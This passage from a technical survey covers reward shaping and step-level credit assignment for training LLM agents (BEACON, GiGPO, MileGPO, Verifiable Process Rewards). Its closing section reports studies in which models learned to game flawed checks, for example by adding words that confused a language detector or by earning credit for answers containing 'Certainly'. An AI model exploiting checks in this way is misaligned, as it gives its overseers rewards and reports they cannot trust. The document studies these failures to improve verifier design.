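Partial credit can be given early in training and phased out later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm called PIES that reduces the extra reward during training so that the original best policy is optimal again by the end. This requires the extra reward to reach zero. ADMIRE does not meet this condition after 100 epochs, when its weight is still above a third of its starting value.

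Wang tried gradually reducing the bonus's weight with GRPO, but the agent still collapsed, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a shrinking weight just as it cancels a small one. Only removing the bonus completely, while it still seemed to be helping, prevented the collapse.

*Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes* (2026) ties the decay to the agent's performance instead of a fixed schedule. It gives credit for progress only where runs pass through the same state and have the same return, and it reduces this credit as successful runs become more common. This makes sense because an agent stuck at a 2% success rate still needs partial credit, no matter how long it has trained.

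For the refund agent, a reasonable design would reward changes in the share of milestones passed and keep the final value. This milestone reward would have a much smaller weight than the reward for success, and its weight would fall to zero as the success rate rose. The algorithm would subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so the designer should also train a version with outcome rewards alone and compare how often the two versions complete the refund, not how many milestones they pass.

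## Crediting the steps between milestones

A program that checks the milestones after every action can detect exactly when the return record for order 1042 appeared, but not which earlier actions led to it. Suppose the agent opened the order, looked at the customer's profile, went back, opened the return form, filled it in and submitted it. Only the submission made the check pass, but opening the form and filling it in were just as necessary, while the visit to the profile contributed nothing.

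Despite these differences, GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, so it can punish useful work in a failed run. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured how often this could happen in diffusion language models, which fill in words across a whole text instead of writing them in order. About 8 to 38% of the segments in failed answers had raised the chance of success, while about 1 to 5% of those in successful answers had lowered it.

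### Three ways to divide the credit

The simplest option is to pay only the action that passes the check. Pointless clicks then earn nothing, but neither does the groundwork.

Spreading the credit evenly over all the actions since the last milestone rewards the preparatory actions, but it also gives the visit to the customer's profile as much credit as the submission. Wang, Gooding and colleagues use a version of this even split for the progress labels in MiRA.

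Credit can also decrease with distance from the milestone, so that the submission gets the most and each earlier action gets slightly less. This assumes that actions close to the milestone usually contributed more, which is only a rule of thumb. ADMIRE, the phone-agent method of Zheng and colleagues, combines two of these approaches. It rewards only the matching actions in successful runs, but in failed runs it also rewards every later action.

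### How BEACON scores each action

BEACON, which Wang, Yan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses fading credit. For each group of runs, it works as follows:

1. A *milestone detector* examines each transition, meaning the state before an action, the action and the state after it. It returns 1 if the transition completed a subgoal and 0 otherwise.
2. The algorithm cuts the run after each milestone. If the milestones fall at steps t_1, t_2, …, t_K, segment k contains the steps after t_(k−1), up to and including t_k. Any steps after the last milestone form an unfinished segment.
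3. Each step t in a completed segment gets the reward r_t = R · γ^(t_k − t), where R is the reward for a milestone and γ is 0.95. Steps in the unfinished segment get 0.
4. The algorithm compares these rewards only among runs that reached milestone k. The *segment-level advantage* of a step is its reward minus a baseline. To get the baseline, the algorithm takes each run's average reward per step in segment k, then averages over the runs.
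5. The final advantage is A_run + λ · A_seg, where A_run is GRPO's advantage for the whole run, A_seg is the segment-level advantage and λ is 1.

The detector works differently in each environment. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, it searches the environment's replies for patterns, such as confirmation that the agent has picked up an object. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, it looks for page changes that bring the agent closer to the target product. ScienceWorld, a set of virtual science experiments, reports completed subgoals itself.

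Suppose that two runs have opened order 1042. One creates the return in three steps, and the other makes three pointless clicks first and takes six. With R = 1, the steps of the short segment earn 0.9025, 0.95 and 1, an average of 0.951. The long segment's steps earn between 0.774 and 1, an average of 0.883. The baseline is therefore 0.917. The table gives the resulting advantages, along with those from the other two ways of dividing the credit, which correspond to γ = 0 and γ = 1:

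| Steps left until the milestone | Reward, γ = 0.95 | Advantage, γ = 0.95 | Advantage, last step only (γ = 0) | Advantage, even credit (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (long segment only) | 0.774 | −0.143 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 (long segment only) | 0.815 | −0.102 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 (long segment only) | 0.857 | −0.060 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.903 | −0.014 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.950 | +0.033 | −0.25 | 0 |
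| 0 (creates the return) | 1 | +0.083 | +0.75 | 0 |

Fading credit discourages the three pointless clicks only because they came first. It sets a step's credit by its distance from the milestone, whether or not the step was useful. If the agent had opened and filled in the form, made the pointless clicks and then submitted it, opening the form would get −0.143 and the last pointless click +0.033.

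Even credit has no effect at all under this formula. Every step earns R, the baseline is also R, and BEACON reduces to GRPO.

The formula also doesn't reward a run just for reaching a milestone. A run that never creates the return gets a segment-level advantage of zero for its unfinished segment, while the six-step run, which does create it, averages −0.034. Within a milestone's comparison group, the segment term favours short routes and the last few steps.

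This term can outweigh the penalty on a good action in a failed run only if R is large enough. If one of eight runs succeeds, each failure has a run-level advantage of −0.38. With R = 1, the action that creates the return in a failed run gets −0.38 + 0.08 = −0.30, so the update still discourages it. With R = 10, it gets +0.45. Wang and colleagues list λ and γ among their settings but not R. In one of their examples, milestone actions in a failed run get +0.51, which the formula can produce only if R is greater than 1.

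When milestones can come in any order, BEACON may compare segments that contain different work, because it defines "reached milestone k" as having passed at least k milestones. If one run creates the return as its second milestone and another issues the refund as its second, the algorithm compares those two segments. A designer could avoid this by grouping segments by which milestone they reach.

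### When earlier history still matters

Scoring segments separately makes sense only if what happened before a milestone has little effect on what comes after it. Wang and colleagues call this the *milestone Markov property*:

P(later segments | milestone state, earlier segments) ≈ P(later segments | milestone state)

Once the return record exists, for example, the refund should be equally easy whether the agent created the record in three steps or six. Wang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a step's segment-level advantage has almost no covariance with the rewards in later segments. A mistake in the notification therefore doesn't distort the credit for creating the return.

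The assumption fails when an agent shops with a budget. Suppose an agent has $300 to buy a desk and a chair, with a milestone for each purchase, and no suitable chair costs less than $50. In one run, the agent buys the first desk it finds, for $280, in three steps. In another, it compares prices and buys a $150 desk in six steps. Both runs pass the first milestone, but the segment-level advantage is higher for the first run because it took fewer steps. That run has only $20 left for a chair, so it fails, but the failure affects only the run-level advantage. If every run in the group fails, the run-level advantage is zero and can't offset the error.

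The money left is part of the environment's state, so a comparison of complete states would account for it. BEACON loses this information because it groups runs by milestones. The designer can restore it with a stricter check that the agent has bought a desk and still has at least $50.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources and time can weaken the assumption. In their own ALFWorld experiments, a run ends after 30 steps, so a slow start leaves fewer steps for the rest of the task.

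### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, had already credited individual steps without milestones. Their method, GiGPO, finds environment states that occur more than once in a group of runs, such as the same page of search results. It groups the actions the agent took from each such state and compares what followed.

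For each action, GiGPO adds up the later rewards, discounting each by γ per step of delay. It subtracts the state's average from this sum and, in one variant, divides by the standard deviation. It then adds the result to the ordinary advantage for the whole run.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one run, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another, it goes to the next page of results and eventually fails. Suppose the purchase comes one step after the right click and γ is 0.95. The right click then has a return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.95³ = 0.857, and the next page 0. Subtracting the mean return, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click gets about 70% as much credit as the right one because the run recovered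 from it.

Small groups cause another error. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a state in which the agent takes a good action m times and a bad one once. If the good action succeeds with probability p₊ and the bad one with probability p₋, the bad action gets the higher advantage with probability p₋(1 − p₊^m). With five good actions that each succeed 80% of the time and one bad action that succeeds 30% of the time, this happens about 20% of the time.

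GiGPO relies on recurring states and reduces to GRPO if no states match. When Feng and colleagues trained agents with it on ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of its groups contained only one action. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight actions, which suggests that all eight runs were following much the same route. These measurements don't show recurrence becoming rarer as agents improve, as Wang and colleagues argue it does. Exact matches would be harder to find in office software, where a timestamp or a new message can make two otherwise identical pages differ. Feng and colleagues suggest approximate matching as a solution.

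The agent may also know different things in two runs that reach the same page. For example, it may have read the shop's refund rules in only one of them. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore compares runs at several lengths of shared history. Longer histories match the agent's situation more closely but often leave small groups. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He and colleagues, 2026) likewise computes each step's advantage within several groups and combines these advantages with adaptive weights. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) groups steps by what the agent believes about the environment, which avoids creating many groups with only one step when the agent sees only part of the state.

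### BEACON's results

When Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with GRPO, fewer than 27% of runs fully succeeded. As mentioned in the introduction, another 39 to 47% reached a milestone but received no reward. Even after 150 rounds of training, about 55% of samples had almost no advantage under GRPO, compared with about 10% under BEACON. BEACON reached a 60% success rate by round 50, while GRPO needed 120 rounds.

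The table gives the final success rates for two sizes of model:

| Test | GRPO, 1.5B | GiGPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | GiGPO, 7B | BEACON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, long tasks | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% | 77.6% | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 72.8% | 79.7% |

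BEACON has the best results throughout, but its long-task result comes from very few tasks. The "long" column is identical to the results for one type of chore, in which the agent must find two objects and put both away. Wang and colleagues evaluated 128 samples from a single training run, and the percentages for the different chores fit a sample in which the 1.5B model completed 13 of 14 two-object tasks. The 95% confidence interval for 13 out of 14 is about 66% to almost 100%, which excludes GRPO's 53.5% but includes GiGPO's 79.5%.

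In relative terms, BEACON's success rate with the 1.5B model was 26% higher than GRPO's on short tasks, 18% higher on medium tasks and 74% higher on long tasks. The gain therefore did not rise steadily with task length.

Wang and colleagues evidently copied their GRPO and GiGPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop from Feng and colleagues, who published the same figures, to the decimal, a year earlier. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) also takes its baselines from published tables, which saves computing time but mixes different training set-ups. Feng and colleagues reported two variants of GiGPO, and the BEACON table uses the weaker one in several places. Against the stronger variant, BEACON's lead shrinks from 10.6 to 8.2 points on WebShop with the 1.5B model, and from 10.8 to 4.8 points on long ALFWorld tasks with the 7B model.

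BEACON also uses information that GRPO and GiGPO don't, namely the milestones its detector supplies. This matters most on ScienceWorld, where the environment reports subgoals directly. A fairer test of the segments would train GRPO with partial rewards for the same milestones. Wang and colleagues did not run one, so their main results don't separate the benefit of knowing the milestones from the benefit of dividing credit between them.

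### What the ablations show

The ablations, in which Wang and colleagues changed one part of BEACON at a time, say more about where the gain comes from. All of them use the 1.5B model:

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half the milestones dropped | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Cuts at random positions | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Credit for the milestone step only | 81.2% | 62.1% |
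| Even credit within a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| No segment-level advantage (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| No run-level advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Cutting runs at random points scored almost the same as GRPO, so the cuts have to mark real progress to help much. The detector doesn't have to catch every milestone, though. BEACON stayed 10 points ahead of GRPO on ALFWorld when it missed a random half of them. But random omissions are a fairly mild test. A detector that always misses the same milestone, or reports one the agent hasn't reached, could do more damage.

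Fading credit beat both alternatives by at least 10 points on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues say even credit did poorly on ALFWorld because it hides the difference between critical and preparatory actions and so misleads training. But in their formula, even credit cancels out completely and leaves GRPO, which would be a simpler explanation. The ALFWorld scores fit this, at 71.8% for even credit and 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, however, even credit scored 7.3 points more than GRPO, which can't be explained by the published formula. Either the code differs from the formula, or the gap comes from chance and from differences between the new experiments and the copied baseline. In the second case, the same differences may account for some of BEACON's lead.

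Without the run-level advantage, success on ALFWorld fell sharply to 23.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning actions that reach milestones but don't lead to a finished task. On WebShop, where each milestone brings the agent closer to the right product, the method still beat GRPO by 11 points without the run-level advantage. A designer can't know in advance which kind of task a new set of milestones resembles, so keeping the outcome in the advantage is safer.

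### MileGPO: inferring milestones from the runs

Writing BEACON's detector requires knowledge of the environment. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tried to infer the milestones from only the runs and their final results. It built on GraphGPO, which merges a group of runs into one graph. Identical observations become a single point, and actions connect the points. GraphGPO gives an action more credit the closer it brings the agent to a successful final state. About 74% of transitions start from a state that several runs share, but distance often doesn't distinguish between the actions available there. In WebShop, 72.7% of pairs of actions from the same state got equal credit.

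MileGPO adds three steps:

1. *Find candidates.* Any state that a successful run passed through before the end can become a milestone. A state that only failed runs visited becomes a *trap* if several runs reached it or if a run returned to it.
2. *Weight them.* A milestone scores higher if the runs that visited it succeeded more often than the group as a whole, if many successful runs visited it, and if it has many connections in the graph. Actions earn credit for moving towards milestones and lose credit for moving towards traps.
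3. *Check the local evidence.* A milestone gains weight if an action leading to it shortened the distance to the goal, or succeeded more often than other actions from the same state. Milestones without enough support lose weight.

Suppose four of eight refund runs succeed, and five runs, including all the successful ones, submit the return form. The success rate among those five is 80%, compared with 50% for the whole group, so submitting the form is a good candidate for a milestone. All eight runs visit the admin system's home page, so the success rate among runs that visit it is no higher than the group's. But the page scores points because every successful run visits it and many routes pass through it. Without further checks, MileGPO could treat visiting the home page as progress.

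The experiments confirm that finding candidates is not enough. Qian and colleagues retrained GiGPO and GraphGPO for 300 rounds because neither had stopped improving under its original settings, and compared them with versions of MileGPO on the same 1.5B model:

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| MileGPO, candidates only | 89.7% | 73.8% |
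| MileGPO, candidates with weights | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

When MileGPO weighted all candidates equally, it did slightly worse than GraphGPO, which has no milestones. The full version of MileGPO beat GraphGPO by about three points on ALFWorld and nearly four on WebShop.

MileGPO doesn't solve reward collapse, because it needs at least one successful run in the group to find any milestone. If all eight refund attempts fail, it can only identify and penalise traps, which are states that runs keep revisiting. The page with a correctly created return could be one of them. MileGPO also rewards moving towards a milestone without penalising moving away, so it lacks the protection against loops that potential-based rewards provide. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

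Other methods divide a run by what the agent was trying to do. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), a model reads the agent's messages and groups consecutive actions that served the same purpose. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) has a coding agent state its current theory of a bug's cause and cuts the run whenever the theory changes. These statements add 9.8% to the text the agent writes and require no milestone detector, but the benefit for training is unclear. After training on 2,551 pairs of better and worse theories, the model changed its choice on four of 60 test questions that resembled the training data, all for the better, and on none of 91 questions designed to be difficult. Neither kind of boundary is a verified milestone, because no program has confirmed that the agent made progress.

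### Measuring what a step contributed

The before-and-after test that shows whether a milestone brings the agent closer to its goal can also assign credit to individual steps. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to one short segment per group of runs, because testing every step would take too much compute. A language model compares a successful run with the failed ones and proposes the segment that led to the success. The agent then continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the segment's actions get the increase as a bonus.

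With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.1% with GRPO to 64.4%. Choosing the segments at random gave 59.7%, so extra credit helped only when the segment was likely to matter. A designer could test the segments between milestones in the same way. However, Jung and colleagues' method applies only to groups with at least one success, and it requires software that allows exact resets.

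The effects of single actions are hard to measure even with many repetitions. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, chose 172 decisions from ALFWorld runs and compared the agent's action with four alternatives. The agent continued 16 times after each action, and Zhang repeated the experiment, for 27,520 continuations in total. In the second set, the effect was distinguishable from zero for only three of the 172 decisions. The sizes of the effects were fairly consistent between the two sets, with a correlation of 0.74, but their order was much less so, with a rank correlation of 0.33. This is an argument for crediting whole segments, whose effects are likely to be larger, and for not relying much on the exact credit of any one action.

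### Replications and larger models

No independent rerun of BEACON seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor any test of it on a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Qian and colleagues did not include BEACON in their comparison, but they did train GiGPO for longer. On familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, GiGPO reached 92.1% after 300 rounds, about the same as BEACON's 91.4% after 150. On WebShop, GiGPO reached 76.2% and BEACON 75.6%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qian and colleagues allowed more steps per run on both benchmarks, but they suggest that BEACON's advantage may lie partly in faster learning rather than a better final agent.

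Jung and colleagues independently tested GiGPO by training newer models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and found much smaller gains than the original paper reported. GiGPO raised the smaller model's average score from 54.1% to 55.5% but barely changed the larger model's, which was 59.9% with GiGPO and 60.1% without it. The larger model gained three points on ALFWorld and lost nearly five on WebShop.

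ALFWorld is also becoming too easy to separate methods. *TSBPO* (October 2026) reported 97.8% on familiar tasks and 96.6% on unfamiliar ones with a 1.5B model first trained on examples. Longer tasks in real software would better test whether credit between milestones helps. The closest evidence is ProCredit's gain from crediting each turn separately, which held for models of up to 35B parameters. ProCredit doesn't use BEACON's segments or fading credit, so its result supports crediting progress where it happens, but not any particular way of dividing that credit among the earlier steps.

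## Checking every action when a solver exists

Between milestones, a training algorithm has to estimate which actions helped. This is unnecessary in the few kinds of task that have a *solver*, an algorithm that can compute a good next action from any state. The solver can score each action the agent takes, which is like having a milestone at every step.

### How Verifiable Process Rewards work

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, call this method Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR). They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three puzzles, each with its own solver:

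- In *Sokoban*, the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The solver is a breadth-first search, which tries sequences of moves in order of length until one solves the puzzle.
- In *Sudoku*, the solver finds the puzzle's only solution and accepts any entry that agrees with it.
- In *Minesweeper*, the agent has to open every safe cell on a grid. Each open cell shows how many of its neighbours hold mines. The solver lists every arrangement of mines that fits these numbers and calculates each cell's chance of holding one. It accepts opening a cell with the lowest chance, or flagging a cell that must hold a mine.

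An action that the solver accepts scores +1, any other legal action scores 0, and an illegal or unreadable one scores −1. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent proposes four actions for the current state.
2. The solver scores all four.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average of the four scores from each one. It later rescales the results across the whole batch to get the advantages. If all four scores are equal, it ignores the group.
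4. The environment carries out the action with the highest score, choosing at random if several tie. This leads to the next state.

VPR trains the model on all four proposed actions but carries out only one. GiGPO can compare actions only where several runs happen to reach the same state, whereas VPR creates the comparison by proposing several actions at one state. VPR gives no reward for finishing the puzzle and doesn't credit an action for anything that happens later.

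Carrying out the best of four proposals lets training reach late stages of a puzzle. Suppose the agent picks an accepted action 80% of the time. With one proposal per move, it would make twenty accepted moves in a row in about 1% of runs. With four independent proposals per move, at least one is accepted 99.8% of the time, so about 97% of runs get through twenty moves. But the agent gets only one proposal per move when it plays alone, so it will make mistakes and land in states that it rarely saw in training.

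### One Minesweeper state by hand

Take a board of nine cells with two mines. The top row is open and the other six cells are hidden:

```
1 1 1
? ? ?
? ? ?
```

The middle 1 touches all three cells of the second row, so that row holds exactly one mine. The left 1 touches only the left and centre cells of that row, and the right 1 only the centre and right cells. Both outer 1s must touch the mine, so it is in the centre, and the cells on either side are safe. Each cell in the bottom row has a 1/3 chance of holding the other mine.

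Suppose the agent proposes these four actions:

| Proposed action | Chance of a mine | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left cell of the second row | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Flag the centre cell | 1 | +1 | +0.75 |
| Open the bottom-left cell | 1/3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Open the top-left cell, which is already open | 0 | −1 | −1.25 |

The environment carries out one of the first two actions at random. Both earn the same reward, although the game can be won without placing any flags. Opening the centre cell would certainly have lost the game, but it would have scored 0, the same as opening the bottom-left cell.

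### Results in the games and beyond

Yuan and colleagues compared VPR with GRPO trained only on whether the agent completed the puzzle:

| Game | GRPO, outcome reward | VPR | Solver's time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.2% | 28.4% | 98 ms |
| Sudoku | 29.0% | 80.6% | 0.07 ms |
| Minesweeper | 4.2% | 32.6% | 0.46 ms |

A Sudoku with 40 blanks is solved only if all 40 entries are right, so small differences in accuracy compound. If errors are independent and can't be corrected, increasing the accuracy of each entry from 97% to 99.5% would raise the success rate from about 30% to 82%.

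The comparison is not entirely even. Both methods began each update with 256 responses, but VPR started from 64 puzzles and GRPO from 32, and Yuan and colleagues note that the methods used different amounts of computation for later moves. The solvers added at most about a second per update. A larger limitation is that the baseline gave no partial credit, such as for the share of boxes already in place, so the results don't show how much of the gain a few milestones would have produced.

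A solver that can score every move can also play the game better than the trained agent. An earlier version of the paper gives 100% as the optimum for both Sudoku and Minesweeper. The agent is therefore useful only if what it learns carries over to tasks without a solver.

The earlier version, which used Tic-Tac-Toe instead of Sokoban and scored actions as right or wrong, found small gains of this kind. The untrained model averaged 60.9% on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Agents trained with VPR on one game averaged 62.2 to 62.6%, while those trained on outcomes averaged 61.2 to 61.5%. About 70% of the Sudoku agent's gain came from one set of science questions, where its score rose from 43.1% to 50.2%.

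On the household chores in ALFWorld, success rose from 24.2% to between 25.6% and 28.6%, depending on the game. The standard deviations of two to three points come from repeated tests of the same trained model, not from repeated training. In the WebShop store, success went from 1.4% to 2.2% at best. BEACON, which used milestones to train a smaller model directly in these two environments, succeeded more than three-quarters of the time in both, so practice on puzzles does not replace rewards in the software that the agent will use.

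### Good actions that the solver doesn't prefer

A solver can reward poor actions if its definition of a good action is flawed. Suppose a Minesweeper board has three cells in a row and one mine. Each cell holds the mine with probability 1/3, so VPR's solver accepts opening any of them. If the agent opens an end cell and survives, the number there reveals where the mine is, and the agent wins. If it opens the middle cell and survives, the number is always 1, and the agent has to guess between the two ends. Opening an end first therefore wins two games in three, while opening the middle first wins only one in three, but both moves score +1. Without seeing the mines, no player can win this board more than two-thirds of the time on average, so a 100% win rate isn't a realistic optimum for Minesweeper.

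The opposite error is to reject a good action. In Sokoban, a move that begins a slightly longer route to the solution may score 0, the same as pushing a box into a corner it can never leave.

Graded scores reduce this problem. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared two rewards for training three language models on chess puzzles. One credited only the best move, and the other scored each move by its estimated chance of winning. The best-move reward failed completely for two of the models, and the graded reward generally did better, but every model levelled off at solving 25 to 30% of puzzles. The graded scores came from a neural network trained on 15 billion moves labelled by the chess engine Stockfish, so Hwang and colleagues describe the method as a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another. *VAM* (2026) uses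 Stockfish directly and scores a move by its chance of winning plus half its chance of a draw.

Some errors also do more harm than others. In *Apprentice*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on nine browser games, where 93.2% of the steps in expert play are waiting and one badly timed key press can end the run. For each game, they wrote a program that reads the game's internal data and picks an action, and they used these programs to score the agent's choices. They also ran a simulation to estimate how much error each state could tolerate, and gave more weight in training to the states where mistakes mattered most.

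A stronger reason to train an agent when a solver exists is that the agent works from the screen alone, without the internal data. The trained agent completed 57.8% of its attempts, about 40 percentage points more than the best untrained open model. It had also learned from 1,125 successful runs by the programs, so its performance isn't due to the step scores alone. The programs succeeded in 93% of their attempts overall, but in only 74% on one of the games.

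The narrowest action check compares the agent's actions with one recorded solution. *EnvFactory* (2026) points out that an agent can often look up independent facts in any order, or request a different number of search results, and still be right. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward on tasks that require a chain of up to six tool calls. The trained model solved 24% of four-call tasks and none with five or six calls. The penalty for valid alternatives, which Kulkarni and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on final answers, without that penalty, also solved none of the longest tasks. But the untrained model solved at least half of them after seeing three worked examples, so training on recorded solutions made the model worse at these tasks.

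### When there is no solver

Most office tasks have no solver. To score every click in the refund task, a planner would need a complete model of the admin system, including what each button does and how the payment service responds. The four milestone checks need only the resulting records.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) tries to extend a solver's judgments to tasks outside its domain. A planner scores actions in formal planning problems, and a program translates them into sentences used to train a process reward model. The planner computes the training labels, but the trained model's scores on other tasks are predictions.

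#### A checker that can't solve the task

A program can sometimes confirm that a step is valid without being able to complete the solution. The proof assistant Lean checks each command, or tactic, in a mathematical proof and reports where the first error occurs. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) gave every tactic in a complete proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it scored −0.1.

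A valid tactic may not help finish a proof. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model proved 56.7% of the theorems in one benchmark before this training and 56.8% after training on tactic scores alone. Training on complete proofs alone gave 57.9%, and combining the two gave 59.2%. On a second benchmark, the combination brought no improvement with 64 attempts. VPR can do without an outcome reward because the actions its solvers accept usually lead towards a finished puzzle. Lean's acceptance of a tactic doesn't imply such progress, so Kim and Yun needed the outcome reward to direct training towards complete proofs.

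#### An expert model in the solver's place

Yuan and colleagues also adapted VPR to τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which an agent uses software tools and must follow company policy. They replaced the solver with a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which proposed three actions at each state. The agent's action scored +1 if it matched any of the three and 0 if it was valid but matched none. To check for matches, code compared the tool calls, and a language model judged whether two messages to the customer were equivalent.

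The expert had information that the agent lacked, including the customer's full situation, the evaluation criteria and the actions that resolve the case. Yuan and colleagues trained only on tasks that the expert had solved in all four trials, which left 27 airline and 61 retail tasks.

These precautions make the expert's advice more reliable, but no program verifies that the three proposed actions are good or that a fourth is worse. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, and the agent's mistakes can lead to states that the expert never encountered in those trials. The hidden information can even make the expert a poor guide. If it includes the fact that the lamp arrived broken, the expert might create the return immediately, and an agent that sensibly asked the customer what was wrong would score 0. A program can still check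 the final result on τ²-bench, but the step scores are judged process supervision.

#### Contracts on the parts of a program

Another approach checks the form of each intermediate result. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) leaves the main language model unchanged and searches for a program that arranges small components around it. Some components are ordinary code, and others combine code with a small fine-tuned model. Each has a *contract* that specifies its output type and the conditions the output must meet. For example, the component that puts jobs in order must return every job exactly once and respect the declared dependencies. If a contract fails, the search can trace the failure to a specific component.

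Such a contract can accept a well-formed output that is wrong. Suppose a customer is owed $40 on order 1042, and the contract for refunds requires an existing order number and a positive amount. A refund of $400 on order 1042 meets it, and so does a refund of $40 on order 1024. A stricter contract could require both values to appear in the text the agent has read. That would catch the $400 if the figure wasn't in that text, but it would miss the wrong order number if the agent had seen it in search results. The milestone check catches both errors because it compares the shop's records with what this customer is owed. Bhat acknowledges the limit and says that "verification" in the paper doesn't mean formal correctness.

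One of Bhat's experiments shows that programs can follow the type rules and still be inaccurate. Bhat assembled 64 programs at random from components whose types fitted together. Their median accuracy was 17.5%, and a quarter of them solved nothing. Under the same type rules, programs found by a search that also compared final outputs with correct answers had a median accuracy of 65.6%.

The best programs raised the average score of Gemma 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, from 21.6% to 63.9% on four sets of tasks. Not all of this gain is due to contracts, since the components include a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters. On the coding tasks, five main models scored 29% to 68% alone and 78% to 85% inside a program, which suggests that most of the performance came from the components.

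Structural checks can still provide partial credit if the final result has enough weight in the reward. Kulkarni and colleagues reward tool calls that have the correct format, use valid names and parameters, and run without errors, but half of the total reward depends on the final answer. When they gave the answer less weight, the model learned to make valid calls that produced wrong answers.

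## Testing the checks before and during training

Even a carefully written milestone check can contain errors, and some errors do far more harm in training than others.

### Four kinds of error

- A *false pass* gives credit that the agent hasn't earned, such as credit for the right refund when the agent refunded $400.
- A *false failure* withholds credit that the agent has earned, for instance because the payment is still pending.
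- *Random noise* is an error that has nothing to do with what the agent did, such as a database query that sometimes times out.
- An *outdated rule* can cause both false passes and false failures. Suppose the shop starts refunding the $5 delivery charge on broken goods. A check that still expects $40 will reject the correct $45 and accept a refund that is now too small.

A check is *optimistic* if it scores behaviour above its true worth on average, and *pessimistic* if it scores it below.

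Moderate random noise mostly slows training down. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and reversed every test result in a random share p of the groups. Reversing a group's results flips the sign of each advantage A, so the average advantage becomes

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

At p = 0.2, the average update is still in the right direction but has 60% of its strength. Models trained with noise rates up to 20% scored within one percentage point of a model trained without noise, although the 95% confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. The gap was within about two points at 30% noise and much larger at 40%.

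The refund agent is more vulnerable because it succeeds in only 2% of runs. If a check for overall success passed 10% of failed runs at random, about five in six passing runs would be failures. Successful runs would still score higher on average, but the algorithm would need many more runs to detect the difference.

When a check's errors depend on the agent's behaviour, the agent can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals. With an exact check, the models' accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. The researchers then built specific errors into the check.

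False failures usually only delayed learning. When the check rejected correct answers in the models' usual format, the models changed the format and kept improving. Even a check that rejected every answer in English didn't stop them. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if a check rejects every correct answer to one kind of task, the agent can't learn that kind of task from it.

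False passes did more damage. When the check accepted answers that were merely close, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. Accuracy also levelled off when the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", but it fell almost to zero when the word was "python". The results differed because the models wrote "Certainly" before mostly sound arithmetic, while "python" came with code whose output they had made up.

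A check's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the results. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

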